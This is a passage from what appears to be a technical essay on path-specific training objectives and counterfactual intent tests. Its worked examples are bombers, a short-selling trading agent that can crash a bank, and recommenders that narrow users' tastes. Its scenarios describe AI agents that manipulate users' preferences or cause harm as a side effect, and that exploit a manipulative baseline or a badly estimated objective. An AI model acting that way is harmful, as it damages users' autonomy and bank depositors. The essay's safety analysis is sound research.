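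They have no instrumental control incentive on the deaths alone, because bombing is worth 9 whether the civilians live or die. An agent can therefore have additive intent towards a variable without having an instrumental control incentive on it, even though the two concepts share a graphical criterion.

Now let both effects be necessary. Without the deaths the enemy would quickly repair the factory, and without the damage the deaths would achieve nothing:

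| Both are needed | Civilians live (Z = 0) | Civilians die (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | −1 | 9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The answers reverse. If the civilians were going to live, the attackers would not bomb. The natural direct effect is −1 − 0 = −1, so they have subtractive intent. If the civilians were certain to die, the attackers would still have to bomb the factory. The total direct effect is 9 − 0 = 9, so they have no additive intent.

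The attackers in these cases bomb only for what the damage and the deaths bring, so it would be odd if they intended neither. Yet the removal test gives that result when either effect is enough, and the guarantee test gives it when both are needed. Testing the damage alone does not help, because it has the same payoffs as the deaths.

### Testing the deaths and the damage together

The minimality condition allows larger sets, which restore the missing intent. In both cases, bombing is worth 9 and refraining is worth 0. Removal must therefore lower the value of bombing to 0 or less, and a guarantee must raise the value of refraining to 9 or more.

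| Case | Effects changed | Bombing after removal | Refraining after guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Deaths only | 9 | 10 |
| Either is enough | Damage only | 9 | 10 |
| Either is enough | Both | −1 | 10 |
| Both are needed | Deaths only | −1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | Damage only | −1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | Both | −1 | 10 |

When either the deaths or the damage would be enough to justify the raid, the attackers would still raid if one effect were removed, but not if both were. The pair is minimal, so they have subtractive intent towards both effects. When both effects are needed, the attackers would still raid if one were guaranteed, but not if both were, because the raid would then be pointless. The pair is again minimal, so they have additive intent towards both effects. When the removal and guarantee tests can be applied to sets of effects, they agree in both cases.

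The pilot with two separate motives is like Alice, who has several reasons to donate. Neither test finds that he intends the deaths when the deaths are tested alone, but both do when the deaths are tested together with the damage to the plant. Testing the two together still does not show that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths. Removing both the deaths and the damage would make his raid pointless, but so would removing the damage alone, so the pair is not minimal.

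Changing the alternative can have the same effect as enlarging the set. Suppose both effects are needed and the attackers also have a precise weapon that costs the same and damages the factory without killing anyone. Using it is worth −1, because the enemy repairs the factory. If the deaths were guaranteed, using it would be worth 9, as much as the ordinary raid. The attackers therefore have additive intent towards the deaths alone, relative to the precise weapon. The coffee robot came to intend each of its steps in the same way, because the alternative left out just one of them.

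A path-specific objective that imputes only Z never applies the wider test, because it changes the deaths but leaves the damage as the action produces it. When both effects are needed, bombing scores −1 and refraining scores 0, so the trained agent refrains. When either effect is enough, bombing scores 9, so the trained agent bombs. The deaths add nothing to its score, but it carries out the same raid as an ordinary agent that has subtractive intent towards the pair of effects.

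Imputing the damage as well would make bombing score −1 in both cases, but it would also stop Strategic Bomber, because the damage is its only reason to fly. The intent tests avoid this by checking whether a smaller set of variables would be enough, whereas an objective imputes the same variables every time. Imputing both is reasonable only if the designer regards both as delicate. This might be the case for a recommender that could raise clicks either by narrowing users' tastes or by shortening their attention spans, because it should not be trying to do either.

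Kamm's Munitions Grief Case has the payoffs of the table in which both effects are needed. Her attackers bomb a facility that the community would rebuild at once if it were not grieving for its dead. Applied to one variable at a time, the guarantee test implies that they do not intend the deaths, as she wants, but also that they do not intend to damage the facility, which she thinks they plainly do. With D for the damage and A for bombing, the utility is

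U = 10 · Z · D − A.

Swapping Z and D changes nothing, so a test that uses only these payoffs and treats both variables as direct effects of the bombs must give the same result for both. It cannot capture Kamm's distinction between bombing in order to damage the facility and bombing because the deaths will keep it out of use.

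## When the two imputed values give different verdicts

A path-specific objective can score an action with the harm set to zero, or with the harm set to what it would have been under a baseline policy. The two scores differ only if the harm might have happened without the agent.

Let q again be the probability that the harm occurs if the agent refrains. The natural direct effect compares acting with refraining while holding the harm at Z(refrain) in both cases.

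1. With probability q, Z(refrain) is 1. The comparison is then u(act,1) − u(refrain,1), which is CDE(1).
2. With probability 1 − q, Z(refrain) is 0. The comparison is then u(act,0) − u(refrain,0), which is CDE(0).
3. If whether the harm would happen anyway is independent of everything else that affects utility, averaging over the two possibilities gives

NDE = q · CDE(1) + (1 − q) · CDE(0).

The same equation can be written as

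NDE = CDE(0) + q · [CDE(1) − CDE(0)].

The bracketed term is the interaction between the action and the harm, which is 4 clicks in the recommender's payoff table. At q = 0.2 the natural direct effect is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, as before, and it turns positive when q exceeds 0.25. If ordinary posts narrowed users' tastes three times in ten (q = 0.3), a recommender trained with the baseline value would show polarising posts, while one trained with the harm set to zero would not.

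Replacing q with the probability of harm under the action gives the total direct effect, which in this table equals CDE(1).

### When the objectives agree

If the harm never happens under the baseline, q is 0 and the natural direct effect equals CDE(0). *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* shows that this also holds case by case, because the term that separates the two effects is zero for any individual whose baseline mediator equals the constant. The two objectives therefore disagree only in cases where the harm would have happened anyway.

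The objectives also agree if the action and the harm do not interact, because all direct effects are then equal (Columbia Public Health, *Causal Mediation*). *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (Ghassami, 2026) proves a related result for a variable that might be either a cause or an effect of the exposure under study. Ghassami's example is kidney function in people exposed to PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. Poor kidney function may raise the level of these chemicals in the blood, or the chemicals may damage the kidneys.

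In the first case, the analyst averages the exposure's effect over the kidney function people actually have. In the second, the analyst averages it over the kidney function they would have without the exposure, which gives the natural direct effect. The two averages weight the same comparisons differently, so they are equal if the exposure's effect does not vary with kidney function. If kidney function has two values, normal and impaired, the gap between the averages is the interaction between exposure and kidney function times the difference between the two probabilities of impaired function.

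The same product gives the gap between our two objectives, which for the recommender is 4 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.8, the distance from −1 to −0.2. For mediators with many values, Ghassami bounds the gap by multiplying how much the action's effect varies across values of the mediator by how far apart the two distributions of the mediator are. If either is small, the choice of imputed value makes little difference to the objective.

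The trained agents may do the same thing even when the numbers differ. The natural direct effect lies between CDE(0) and CDE(1), so if both are negative, the agent refrains for any value of q.

The two bombers satisfy both conditions in the usual story, where nobody else threatens the children. In Kamm's Munitions Grief Case the action and the harm do interact, but the civilians would live if there were no raid, so the two objectives agree there too. To tell the objectives apart, we need a case where the action and the harm interact and the harm may happen even without the action.

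### A harm that may happen anyway

Suppose a trading agent can sell a bank's shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The agent gains 8 from the trade if the bank fails and loses 2 if it survives. The sale is so large that it starts a panic, and the bank always fails. If the agent doesn't sell, the bank still fails with probability q.

| | Bank survives (Z = 0) | Bank fails (Z = 1) |
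|---|---|---|
| Sell | −2 | 8 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent sells and gains 8. The three readings of "if the harm did not occur" give three different answers about whether it intends the bank to fail:

| Reading | Advantage of selling over refraining | Does the agent intend the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | CDE(0) = −2 | Yes, whatever q is |
| Harm as it otherwise would happen | NDE = 10q − 2 | Only if q is 0.2 or less |
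| Harm whatever the agent does | CDE(1) = 8 | No, whatever q is |

An agent trained with the harm set to zero never sells. An agent trained with the baseline value sells once q exceeds 0.2.

That threshold depends on the stakes. If the agent gains G when the bank fails and loses L when it survives, the natural direct effect is positive when q is greater than L/(L + G). With L = 2, raising G from 8 to 98 lowers the threshold from 20% to 2%. So the more the agent stands to gain from the failure, the less likely the failure has to be for the objective to permit the sale. The sale itself raises the probability of failure from q to 1, and neither objective penalizes this increase.

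The baseline value is not always the more permissive choice. Suppose a raid kills civilians and damages a factory. The deaths alone would weaken the enemy by 10, the damage alone by 4, and both together by 10. The raid costs 1, and another squadron will kill the civilians anyway with probability 0.8. The attackers bomb because bombing is worth 9 and refraining has an expected value of 8. If the civilians were certain to live, bombing would still be worth 3 and refraining 0, so the attackers pass the test with the harm set to zero. With the baseline value, bombing is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, which is less than 8, so they fail. The damage to the factory is not worth the cost of the raid when the deaths will probably make that damage unnecessary. The attackers are therefore bombing partly to make the deaths certain, which the test detects only with the baseline value.

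### Does the trader intend the bank to fail?

Let q be 0.5, so that selling scores 3 under the baseline value. On the second reading, the agent does not intend the failure.

One argument for this answer is that the sale would be a good bet even for a trader too small to affect the bank. A small trader would expect to gain 3, and we wouldn't say that he intends the bank to fail just because he bets that it will. The large trader has the same reason to sell, and that reason is sufficient on its own.

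The first reading cannot make this distinction. Even the small trader would not sell if the bank were certain to survive. CDE(0) depends only on the payoffs, so it is the same whether the action always causes the harm or has no influence on it. By this standard, a shop that stocks pumps before a storm would count as intending the flood. A test of intention based on the first reading therefore also has to require that the action influence the harm. The problem also affects training, because a purchasing agent scored as if there will be no flood has no reason to stock pumps.

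One objection to this answer is that the large trader expects to gain 8, not 3, and the extra 5 comes entirely from making the failure certain. The trader intends the failure by both of Kamm's questions, because it would have less reason to sell without a panic, and the trader would take an easy extra step to bring the bank down.

The average combines two kinds of case. In half of the cases, the bank was going to fail anyway, so the agent gains 8 and its influence adds nothing. In the other half, the agent destroys a bank that would have survived, turning a loss of 2 into a gain of 8. The natural direct effect is positive because the gains in the first half outweigh the losses the agent would make in the second half without its influence. But destroying a bank that would have survived is not justified because other banks would fail anyway.

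Ward and colleagues' definition distinguishes these cases if we add a variable for whether the agent holds the short position. Refraining would be as good as selling if we guaranteed that the agent held the position in every case and that the bank failed in the cases where it would otherwise survive. If we guaranteed any less, refraining would be worse. For every q below 1, the agent therefore intentionally causes the failure in exactly the cases where the bank would otherwise have survived.

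The removal test gives a different result even with the extra variable. Removing the position alone makes selling no better than refraining, so no minimal set contains both the position and the failure. The failure counts as intended only if removing it alone is also enough, which requires a q of 0.2 or less. Testing sets of variables made the two formal tests agree about the earlier raids, but not about the bank.

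One may object that the agent makes a single choice without knowing which case it is in. If q is 0.999, it is motivated almost entirely by the ordinary bet, and it seems harsh to say that it sells in order to destroy the one bank in a thousand that would have survived. However, the agent's influence then adds only 0.01 to its expected gain. At q = 0.5, it adds 5 of the expected gain of 8, which is hard to dismiss as incidental.

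A third option would give better evidence. Suppose the agent can also sell slowly, which gives it the same position without starting a panic and is worth 3 on average. An agent prefers the fast sale only because it brings down the bank. When we compare the fast sale with the slow one, the agent has both subtractive and additive intent towards the failure. When we compare the fast sale with refraining and test the failure alone, it has neither. Kamm looks for the same pattern in an army's choice of attacks.

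A path-specific objective removes the agent's preference for the fast sale without giving it a preference for the slow one. With the bank's fate held at its baseline value, both sales score 3. If the slow sale has slightly higher fees, the trained agent sells fast, and the bank fails as a side effect.

### Describing the harm more narrowly

Part of the disagreement between the objectives comes from how we define the harm in the mediator. Suppose Z records whether this sale causes the bank to fail, instead of whether the bank fails at all. If the agent doesn't sell, Z is always 0, so the constant and the baseline value are the same.

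With the new variable set to 0, the bank can still fail for other reasons. Selling is then worth 8q − 2(1 − q) = 10q − 2, which was the natural direct effect under the old description. A designer who wants the second reading can therefore use a constant, provided that the variable covers only the agent's own contribution. He still needs q, now to estimate what selling is worth rather than to set the imputed value.

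### When the payoffs depend on the same circumstances

The formula for the natural direct effect assumed that the bank's prospects were independent of everything else that affects utility. In a real market they probably would not be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that without the agent, the bank fails only if the economy is weak. In a weak economy the share price has already dropped, so the agent gains just 1 from a failure. In a strong economy nobody expects a failure, so the agent gains 15 from one.

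The average gain is still 8 and q is still 0.5, so the formula would give 3. But if the bank's fate takes its baseline value, the agent gains 1 in a weak economy and loses 2 in a strong one. The natural direct effect is therefore −0.5, and the agent should refrain.

Pearl's general version of the formula handles this by calculating the effect separately for each set of circumstances and then averaging the results:

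NDE = Σ_w P(w) · [q_w · CDE_w(1) + (1 − q_w) · CDE_w(0)].

Here w is the state of the economy, q_w is the probability that the bank fails anyway in that state, and CDE_w is the controlled direct effect in that state. The bank's failure must be independent of the other influences on utility once w is known.

The correction also weakens the trader's defence. If other investors already expect a failure, betting on it earns little. Most of the agent's profit then comes from failures that nobody expected, which are the ones the agent causes.

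### What the agent knows beforehand

So far the agent has chosen without knowing whether the bank would fail anyway. If it finds out before choosing, the right q is the probability given what it has observed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) likewise defines the natural direct effect with the mediator drawn from its baseline distribution among cases with the same earlier information.

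Selling scores 8 if the agent learns that the bank is going to fail (q = 1) and −2 if it learns that the bank is sound (q = 0). The agent therefore sells only when the bank is going to fail anyway, and its sales never destroy a bank that would have survived. Similarly, the barging agent took the short path only when the person was already in the river.

An agent scored with the harm set to zero ignores the information and refrains in both cases, while an ordinary agent sells in both. By the removal test, applied to each case separately, the ordinary agent intends the failure if it knows the bank is sound, but not if it knows the bank is doomed. Comparing "always sell" with "never sell" at q = 0.5 would hide this difference, because the natural direct effect of the whole policy is 3. An agent that sold sound banks too, when it could have sold only doomed ones, should not benefit from that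 average.

Imperfect information has mixed effects. Suppose the agent sees a warning in 90% of the cases where the bank would fail anyway and in 10% of the others. The table shows how often an agent trained with the baseline value destroys a bank that would have survived:

| Chance that the bank fails anyway | No information | Imperfect warning | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% of all cases | 7% | 0% |
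| 10% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

In the first row, the agent without information always sells, because a 30% chance that the bank is doomed is above the threshold. With the warning, it sells only when the warning appears, which raises that chance to 79%, and its remaining mistakes are false alarms.

In the second row, the agent without information never sells. But a warning raises the chance of failure from 10% to 50%, and selling then scores 3. Half of the warnings are false, so the agent destroys sound banks that it would have left alone without the information. The baseline value makes the agent cautious only in proportion to its own possible losses, and when the agent loses 2 on a sale, the bank's depositors may lose far more.

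### A baseline policy that causes the harm

The baseline value can also give the wrong answer if the baseline is badly chosen. Suppose a company replaces a recommender that narrowed every user's tastes. It trains the new one with the tastes users would have had under the old one, perhaps because it has plenty of data on those tastes. The imputed harm is then always 1.

This gives the same scores as setting the harm to 1, so the new recommender shows polarising posts. It would show ordinary posts if the harm were set to 0.

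If the old recommender showed the same polarising posts, the advantage of those posts over ordinary posts in the new score is the total direct effect. A bad enough baseline therefore changes the test from whether the agent would act without its contribution to the harm to whether it would act if the harm were guaranteed.

The proof that path-specific objectives remove the instrumental control incentive holds for any default action, so it does not protect users here. As with a constant of 1, the new recommender narrows users' tastes without having an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the default should come from a trustworthy policy.

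The simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* gives a sense of how much the choice can matter. One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement and drove users' preferences towards a single region. The same recommendations received very different scores depending on whose preferences the evaluation used:

| Preferences used to evaluate the recommendations | Total engagement |
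|---|---|
| Those the recommender produced | 7.49 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 |

Using this recommender as the baseline would be close to using the first row. The scores are not quite path-specific, because the simulated users picked items according to their real preferences before the evaluation replaced those preferences. But they show that a manipulative baseline can make a manipulative recommender look excellent. A constant and an innocent baseline both expose the problem here, though they give different numbers.

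Inspecting the baseline policy is not always enough. Suppose two platforms share the same users, and polarising posts on either one are enough to narrow their tastes. Each designer chooses ordinary posts as the baseline for his platform. If both platforms currently show polarising posts, each designer correctly predicts that users' tastes would narrow even if his own platform stopped. So q is 1 for both, polarising posts score 10 against 7 for ordinary posts, and both recommenders keep showing polarising posts. If both had started with ordinary posts, q would have been 0.2 for each, and both would have kept showing ordinary posts. With the harm set to zero, both would show ordinary posts from either starting point.

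A q of 1 can also be harmless. If users' tastes narrow with age whatever anyone shows them, it makes sense to choose posts that suit those narrower tastes. The formula treats this case the same way as the old recommender and the two platforms, although ageing is the only one of these causes of harm for which nobody is responsible. The designer must decide which causes to treat as given in the baseline.

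### The cases side by side

In the table below, a positive number means that an agent trained with that imputed value acts, so the corresponding test finds no intention to cause the harm. A negative number means that the agent refrains, so the test finds an intention. An ordinary agent would act in every case.

| Case | CDE(0) | CDE(1) | NDE | Intuitive judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror Bomber, q = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Intended |
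| Strategic Bomber, q = 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Not intended |
| Munitions Grief Case, q = 0 | −1 | 9 | −1 | Disputed |
| Raid on a less important factory, q = 0.8 | 3 | −1 | −0.2 | Intended |
| Recommender, q = 0.2 | −1 | 3 | −0.2 | Intended |
| Recommender with a manipulative baseline, q = 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | Intended |
| Short sale, q = 0.1 | −2 | 8 | −1 | Intended |
| Short sale, q = 0.5 | −2 | 8 | 3 | Disputed |
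| Short sale of a bank known to be sound, q = 0 | −2 | 8 | −2 | Intended |
| Short sale of a bank known to be doomed, q = 1 | −2 | 8 | 8 | Not intended |

Setting the harm to zero exactly reproduces the first reading of the counterfactual test. The natural direct effect reproduces the second reading, provided the baseline is the alternative the agent really had and q reflects what the agent knew. Setting the harm to zero agrees with the second reading only if the harm would not have happened anyway, the action and the harm do not interact, or their interaction is too weak to change the sign.

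Setting the harm to 1 reproduces the third reading. It also reproduces the second reading when the harm is certain to happen anyway, or when the interaction is absent or too weak to change the sign.

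## Finding the baseline value in practice

To score polarising posts with a user's tastes at their baseline value, a designer needs U(act, Z(refrain)), the clicks those posts would get if the user had the tastes he would have had under ordinary posts. The payoff tables so far gave the numbers needed to calculate this. A designer who starts from data has to estimate it, and nobody ever observes it.

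A constant is easier to work with than a baseline value. An experiment that randomised both posts and tastes would be difficult and probably unethical, but each user would experience only one combination of the two. For a baseline value, the company would have to show a user ordinary posts to learn what his tastes become, then show him polarising posts with his tastes held at that level, as if he had never seen the ordinary ones.

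Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, recount Robins and Greenland's view that to do this, researchers would have to observe a person under one condition, return everything to its original state, and then observe the same person under the other. That might work for a drug that soon leaves the body, but not for a text, because people remember what they have read.

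### Joining two experiments

The company can, however, run two separate experiments:

1. Show users ordinary posts and record how often their tastes narrow. This gives the probability of each value of Z(refrain).
2. Randomise both posts and tastes, and record the clicks. This gives E[U(act,z)] for each z.

The standard formula combines them:

E[U(act, Z(refrain))] = Σ_z E[U(act,z)] · P(Z(refrain) = z).

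For the original payoff table, this is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, as before. The formula is correct if U(act,z) is independent of Z(refrain). This means that whether a user's tastes would narrow under ordinary posts must be unrelated to how he would respond to polarising posts at any given level of tastes. Statisticians call this cross-world independence, because no one can both see and not see the polarising posts. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes it as the missing link between the two experiments.

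In the next example, the assumption fails. Suppose half of all users are hobbyists and half are partisans, and the company cannot tell them apart. Under ordinary posts, hobbyists' tastes narrow to their hobby, while partisans' tastes stay broad. Polarising posts narrow everyone's tastes. Compared with ordinary posts, they lose 2 clicks from every user, but gain 10 from each partisan whose tastes have narrowed.

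| | Tastes under ordinary posts | Polarising posts, broad tastes | Polarising posts, narrowed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Narrowed | −2 | −2 |
| Partisans | Broad | −2 | 8 |

An ordinary recommender shows polarising posts, which gain 3 clicks on average. To find the natural direct effect, we give each user the tastes they would have had under ordinary posts. Hobbyists then have narrowed tastes and partisans have broad ones, so polarising posts lose 2 clicks with both groups, and the natural direct effect is −2.

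The two experiments give a different answer. In the first, tastes narrow half the time. In the second, polarising posts average −2 with broad tastes and 3 with narrowed ones. The formula therefore gives 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5. It draws the harm afresh from the baseline distribution, so a quarter of its cases are partisans with narrowed tastes, who don't exist under ordinary posts. Those cases account for the extra 2.5 clicks.

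The counterfactual test agrees with −2, but a recommender trained on the fresh draw would still show polarising posts.

If ordinary posts narrowed the partisans' tastes instead of the hobbyists', both experiments would give the same results, but the natural direct effect would be 3. The data are therefore compatible with any value from −2 to 3, depending on how many of the users whose tastes narrow under ordinary posts are partisans. If the company could identify the partisans, it could apply the formula to each group separately and get the right answer, as the bank example required separate calculations for weak and strong economies.

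### An assumption that no experiment can check

According to *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022), no experiment can enforce or falsify cross-world independence, because the two variables arise from conflicting interventions. A controlled direct effect does not require this assumption.

Pearl's causal models treat the background factors of different variables as independent, which implies cross-world independence in a simple model with one mediator. Models in the tradition of Robins restrict only what happens within a single intervention, so they neither imply it nor rule it out.

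The type of user is a hidden factor that can go unnoticed because, unlike most common causes of a mediator and an outcome, it does not distort ordinary comparisons. The type affects tastes but not the clicks in our table among users who see ordinary posts, and it affects only the clicks among users who see polarising posts, because everyone's tastes narrow in that group.

Andrews and Didelez give a medical example with the same structure. They ask how much knee replacement improves older people's quality of life other than by helping them walk faster. They imagine a gene that damages natural knee joints, so carriers walk more slowly without surgery. Surgery removes this effect by replacing the joint, but carriers scar more easily, which lowers their quality of life. People who would walk slowly without surgery therefore tend to benefit less from it, but this connection can't be found by comparing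 people who all had surgery or people who all went without it. No known gene has all these properties, though studies have linked genes to both walking speed and scarring.

Andrews and Didelez then simulated 327,680 versions of this example to see how far the formula could be from the true value. When quality of life was a continuous score, the error reached about three standard deviations of the score's unexplained variation. When quality of life was either good or bad, the error was at most about 0.04 on the probability scale, but this was almost 70% of the effect. The errors were largest when the gene strongly changed how surgery and walking speed interact.

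Without the assumption, an analyst can still calculate the range of effects that fit the data. In that 70% case, the range was −0.424 to 0.566, so even the sign is unknown. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) reports a similar problem in an applied study, where the range for the indirect effect was wide and included zero.

The problem disappears if the action and the mediator do not interact for any individual, but then a constant would work just as well as the baseline value.

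Another approach is to find a marker, present before the action, that identifies who would suffer the harm under the baseline. The natural direct effect is then an average of controlled direct effects, each calculated among people with the same marker value. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) develops this idea with the example of a vaccine that may cause heart inflammation directly but also prevents an infection that causes it. The marker would identify people who would catch the infection if unvaccinated.

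They don't claim that such markers exist in most settings. Their conditions also imply that the treatment can prevent the mediator but never cause it, which would exclude polarising posts. The average requires only a marker that predicts the harm under the baseline. In our example, the type of user would be such a marker.

### A variable on both kinds of path

Tasks with several steps raise another difficulty, even if all the background factors are independent. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates it with AZT, a drug for AIDS. In the paper's model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. An analyst wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received the same antibiotics as they would have without AZT.

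The calculation depends on whether the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT, which affects survival directly, and without AZT, which determines the antibiotic treatment. Experiments show how common pneumonia is with and without AZT, but not how many patients would get it in both cases.

Experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if some variable lies on a permitted path from the action to the outcome and also starts a blocked path to the outcome. Avin and colleagues call this variable a "recanting witness", because it behaves as if the action had one value along the permitted path and another along the blocked one. They prove that experiments can determine the effect if there is no such variable and no hidden factor affects more than one variable.

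A two-step version of the recommender has the same problem. Today the recommender chooses posts, and in the evening half of all users join a discussion group, whichever posts they saw. By tomorrow, only the members' tastes have narrowed. Tomorrow, a member with narrowed tastes clicks 10 times and anyone else clicks 4 times, with one extra click from each user if today's posts were polarising.

The designer is willing to let the recommender gain clicks by recruiting members, but not by changing users' tastes. The score for polarising posts therefore uses the membership those posts produce and the tastes the user would have had under ordinary posts. Those tastes depend on whether he would have joined under ordinary posts, so computing the score requires two values of membership, one for each kind of post.

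| | Score for polarising posts | Score for ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| The same people join under either kind of post | 8 | 7 |
| The people who join under one kind are those who don't under the other | 5 | 7 |

In the first row, half of the users are members with narrowed tastes, who give 11 clicks, and the rest give 5. In the second row, new members have broad tastes and the users with narrowed tastes aren't members, so everyone gives 5. The recommender should show polarising posts in the first case and ordinary posts in the second, but every experiment would have the same results in both.

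Assuming that background factors are independent does not determine how membership under polarising posts relates to membership under ordinary posts, because both are values of one variable and share the same background factor. In Farquhar and colleagues' general model, the ordinary state after the first action is likewise on both kinds of path. They acknowledge that experiments cannot determine their path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

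The designer can calculate one value from the other if an action changes the ordinary state by the same amount for everyone, as in a linear model. The designer could also hold membership at its baseline value everywhere, but then the recommender would get no credit for recruiting members, and the designer wanted to allow that credit.

### Simulators with shared random numbers

A simulator can compute a nested counterfactual in two runs because its background factors are random numbers that the program can reuse. Both values of membership then belong to the same simulated user, so the recanting witness is no longer a problem.

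The random numbers must also play the same role in both runs. If polarising posts trigger an extra event that uses up a random number, every later number shifts by one place, and the second run may no longer describe the same user. Giving each variable at each time step its own random numbers avoids this.

However, a simulator can calculate the baseline value only because its programmer has already decided how the two worlds are connected. As in Carey's two coin-flip models, one programmer might use a random number to determine whether a user joins the group, while another uses it to determine which kind of posts would make him join. Both programs would match the results of every experiment on real users, but the first would train a recommender to show polarising posts and the second would train it not to.

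Training methods may use a fresh draw even when their theory requires the same-world value. Farquhar and colleagues' formal result keeps the same background factors, but their practical policy baseline draws the mediator from its distribution given the present state. The two agree if the present state includes everything that affects both the later harm and the later utility. If the state omits whether a user is a hobbyist or a partisan, the draw leads to a score of +0.5 instead of −2, and taking more draws only makes the estimate of +0.5 more precise.

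Even a complete record of the present cannot include chance events after the decision, such as who joins the group. Decoupled approval and Taylor's two-draw proposal also use separate draws, so their values can differ from the same-world value for similar reasons.

A fresh draw from the baseline still removes the agent's incentive to control the harm. But the error can change which action the agent chooses, and it means the training objective no longer corresponds to the counterfactual test.

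### Inferring preferences that nobody observed

A company has records of what its users clicked on, but not of the preferences they would have had under another recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tries to infer those preferences from the records. Its main assumption is a known choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice from a user's preferences and the items on offer. In the experiments, users were more likely to choose items that suited their current preferences.

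An assumption like this seems necessary because choices are the only evidence of preferences. The method trains a neural network on past interactions to estimate a user's preferences at each step, so the designer does not need to know how preferences change. It checks the estimates by passing them through the choice model and comparing the predicted choices with the real ones.

To estimate what would have happened under another recommender, the method works backwards and then forwards:

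1. From a user's later choices, it estimates his preferences before he first used the system.
2. Starting from that estimate, it simulates many histories under the other recommender and averages the resulting preferences.

This estimates only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of his state of mind, such as what he expected the system to show him. The simulated histories also redraw later chance events instead of keeping the ones that happened to him. The result therefore lies somewhere between a same-world value and a fresh draw.

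Different preferences may also lead to the same choices, and then they cannot be told apart using the records alone. In that case, the method relies on the form of the network to pick out the right ones, which worked in the experiments. Predictions about a new recommender also depend on past data varied enough to cover the histories it would produce.

The tests used simulated users, whose true preferences were available for comparison. Estimates stayed fairly accurate when the choice model was somewhat wrong, and a company could detect a worse choice model because it predicted choices less well. Estimates for the manipulative recommender were less reliable. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, its true engagement score was −1.09, but the estimate was 2.05. The method still ranked it below a recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.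 That ranking is enough to choose between those two systems, but a path-specific objective compares individual actions, and an error of that size could reverse many of the comparisons.

### Effects that stay within one world

Some statisticians use interventional effects, which experiments can determine without the cross-world assumption. To define these effects, they assign each person a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution under a chosen action, often among people with similar measured characteristics, rather than the value that person would have had.

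Nabi and Benkeser object that such an effect may not describe how the treatment actually works, and that doctors would rarely assign mediator values at random. The second objection matters less for a training objective, because the random draw is used only to compute the score. The first matters more, because the hobbyists and partisans show that an agent can pass this test and still depend on the harm it causes.

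A designer who accepts this limitation should condition the draw on as much information about the user as possible. The draw must also come from the baseline distribution. Nabi and Benkeser's version of the interventional direct effect instead draws the mediator from its distribution under the treatment, so it would have the same flaw as the total direct effect if used as an objective.

A fresh draw can also change the score of the baseline action. In the discussion-group example, ordinary posts actually get 7 clicks. If tastes come from an independent draw, only a quarter of users are members with narrowed tastes, and the score falls to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. Polarising posts score 6.5, so the recommender shows them whichever way membership works. This is one reason interventional direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect.

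Organic effects also concern the mediator's distribution, but they don't require anyone to set its value for each person. They are defined by an intervention that gives the mediator the distribution it would have had under the baseline, while leaving its relationship to the outcome unchanged. A company might add varied posts from outside the recommender to every feed, so that tastes narrow only as often as they would under ordinary posts. It could then reward the recommender with real clicks, without imputing a value. However, the added posts would have to prevent extra narrowing whatever strategy the recommender learned. If certain recommended posts could still narrow tastes, training would reward the recommender for finding them.

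The separable effects approach divides the action into two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only in other ways. These components correspond to the two copies of an agent's decision we pictured earlier, but they would be real parts of the action that someone could change separately. Nabi and Benkeser suggest that the division may be reasonable for some vaccines, where some ingredients produce immunity and others produce side effects.

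Suppose a recommender chooses both topics and headlines. If headlines affect clicks only by changing users' tastes, and topics affect clicks without changing tastes, the company can show the recommender's chosen topics under plain headlines and reward it for the clicks users actually make. The company could also keep the plain headlines after training, which would prevent the harm from changing tastes instead of just leaving it out of the reward.

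Real headlines probably don't divide so neatly, because an inflammatory headline can attract clicks from a user whose tastes haven't changed. The division also wouldn't solve the discussion-group problem. The part of the posts that persuades users to join affects clicks both through membership itself and through the tastes that membership changes, so the designer cannot assign it to either component.

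## What training on either objective leaves in place

Suppose the designer solves these estimation problems and can score every action exactly as he intended, with users' tastes held at a constant or at their baseline value. He trains a recommender on that score and announces that it is safe for users' tastes. He could mean any of three things:

1. The training objective gives the recommender no incentive to influence users' tastes.
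2. The trained recommender does not intend to influence them.
3. Users' tastes come to no harm.

Cutting the paths through the mediator guarantees only that the objective gives no incentive to change users' tastes. A recommender trained on such an objective may still intend to change them, because training does not always produce a system that pursues the training objective. A recommender that does not intend to change tastes may also still ruin them as a side effect.

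### Losing a deterrent

The delivery robot drove too fast because its score left out crashes. A baseline value can remove a deterrent in the same way. Suppose alarming posts get 5 more clicks than ordinary posts from a calm user. But alarming posts always make users anxious, and an anxious user who sees them closes the app, so they get 15 fewer clicks than ordinary posts. Ordinary posts never make anyone anxious, so q = 0. The table counts clicks relative to ordinary posts.

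| | Calm user (Z = 0) | Anxious user (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming posts | 5 | −15 |
| Ordinary posts | 0 | 0 |

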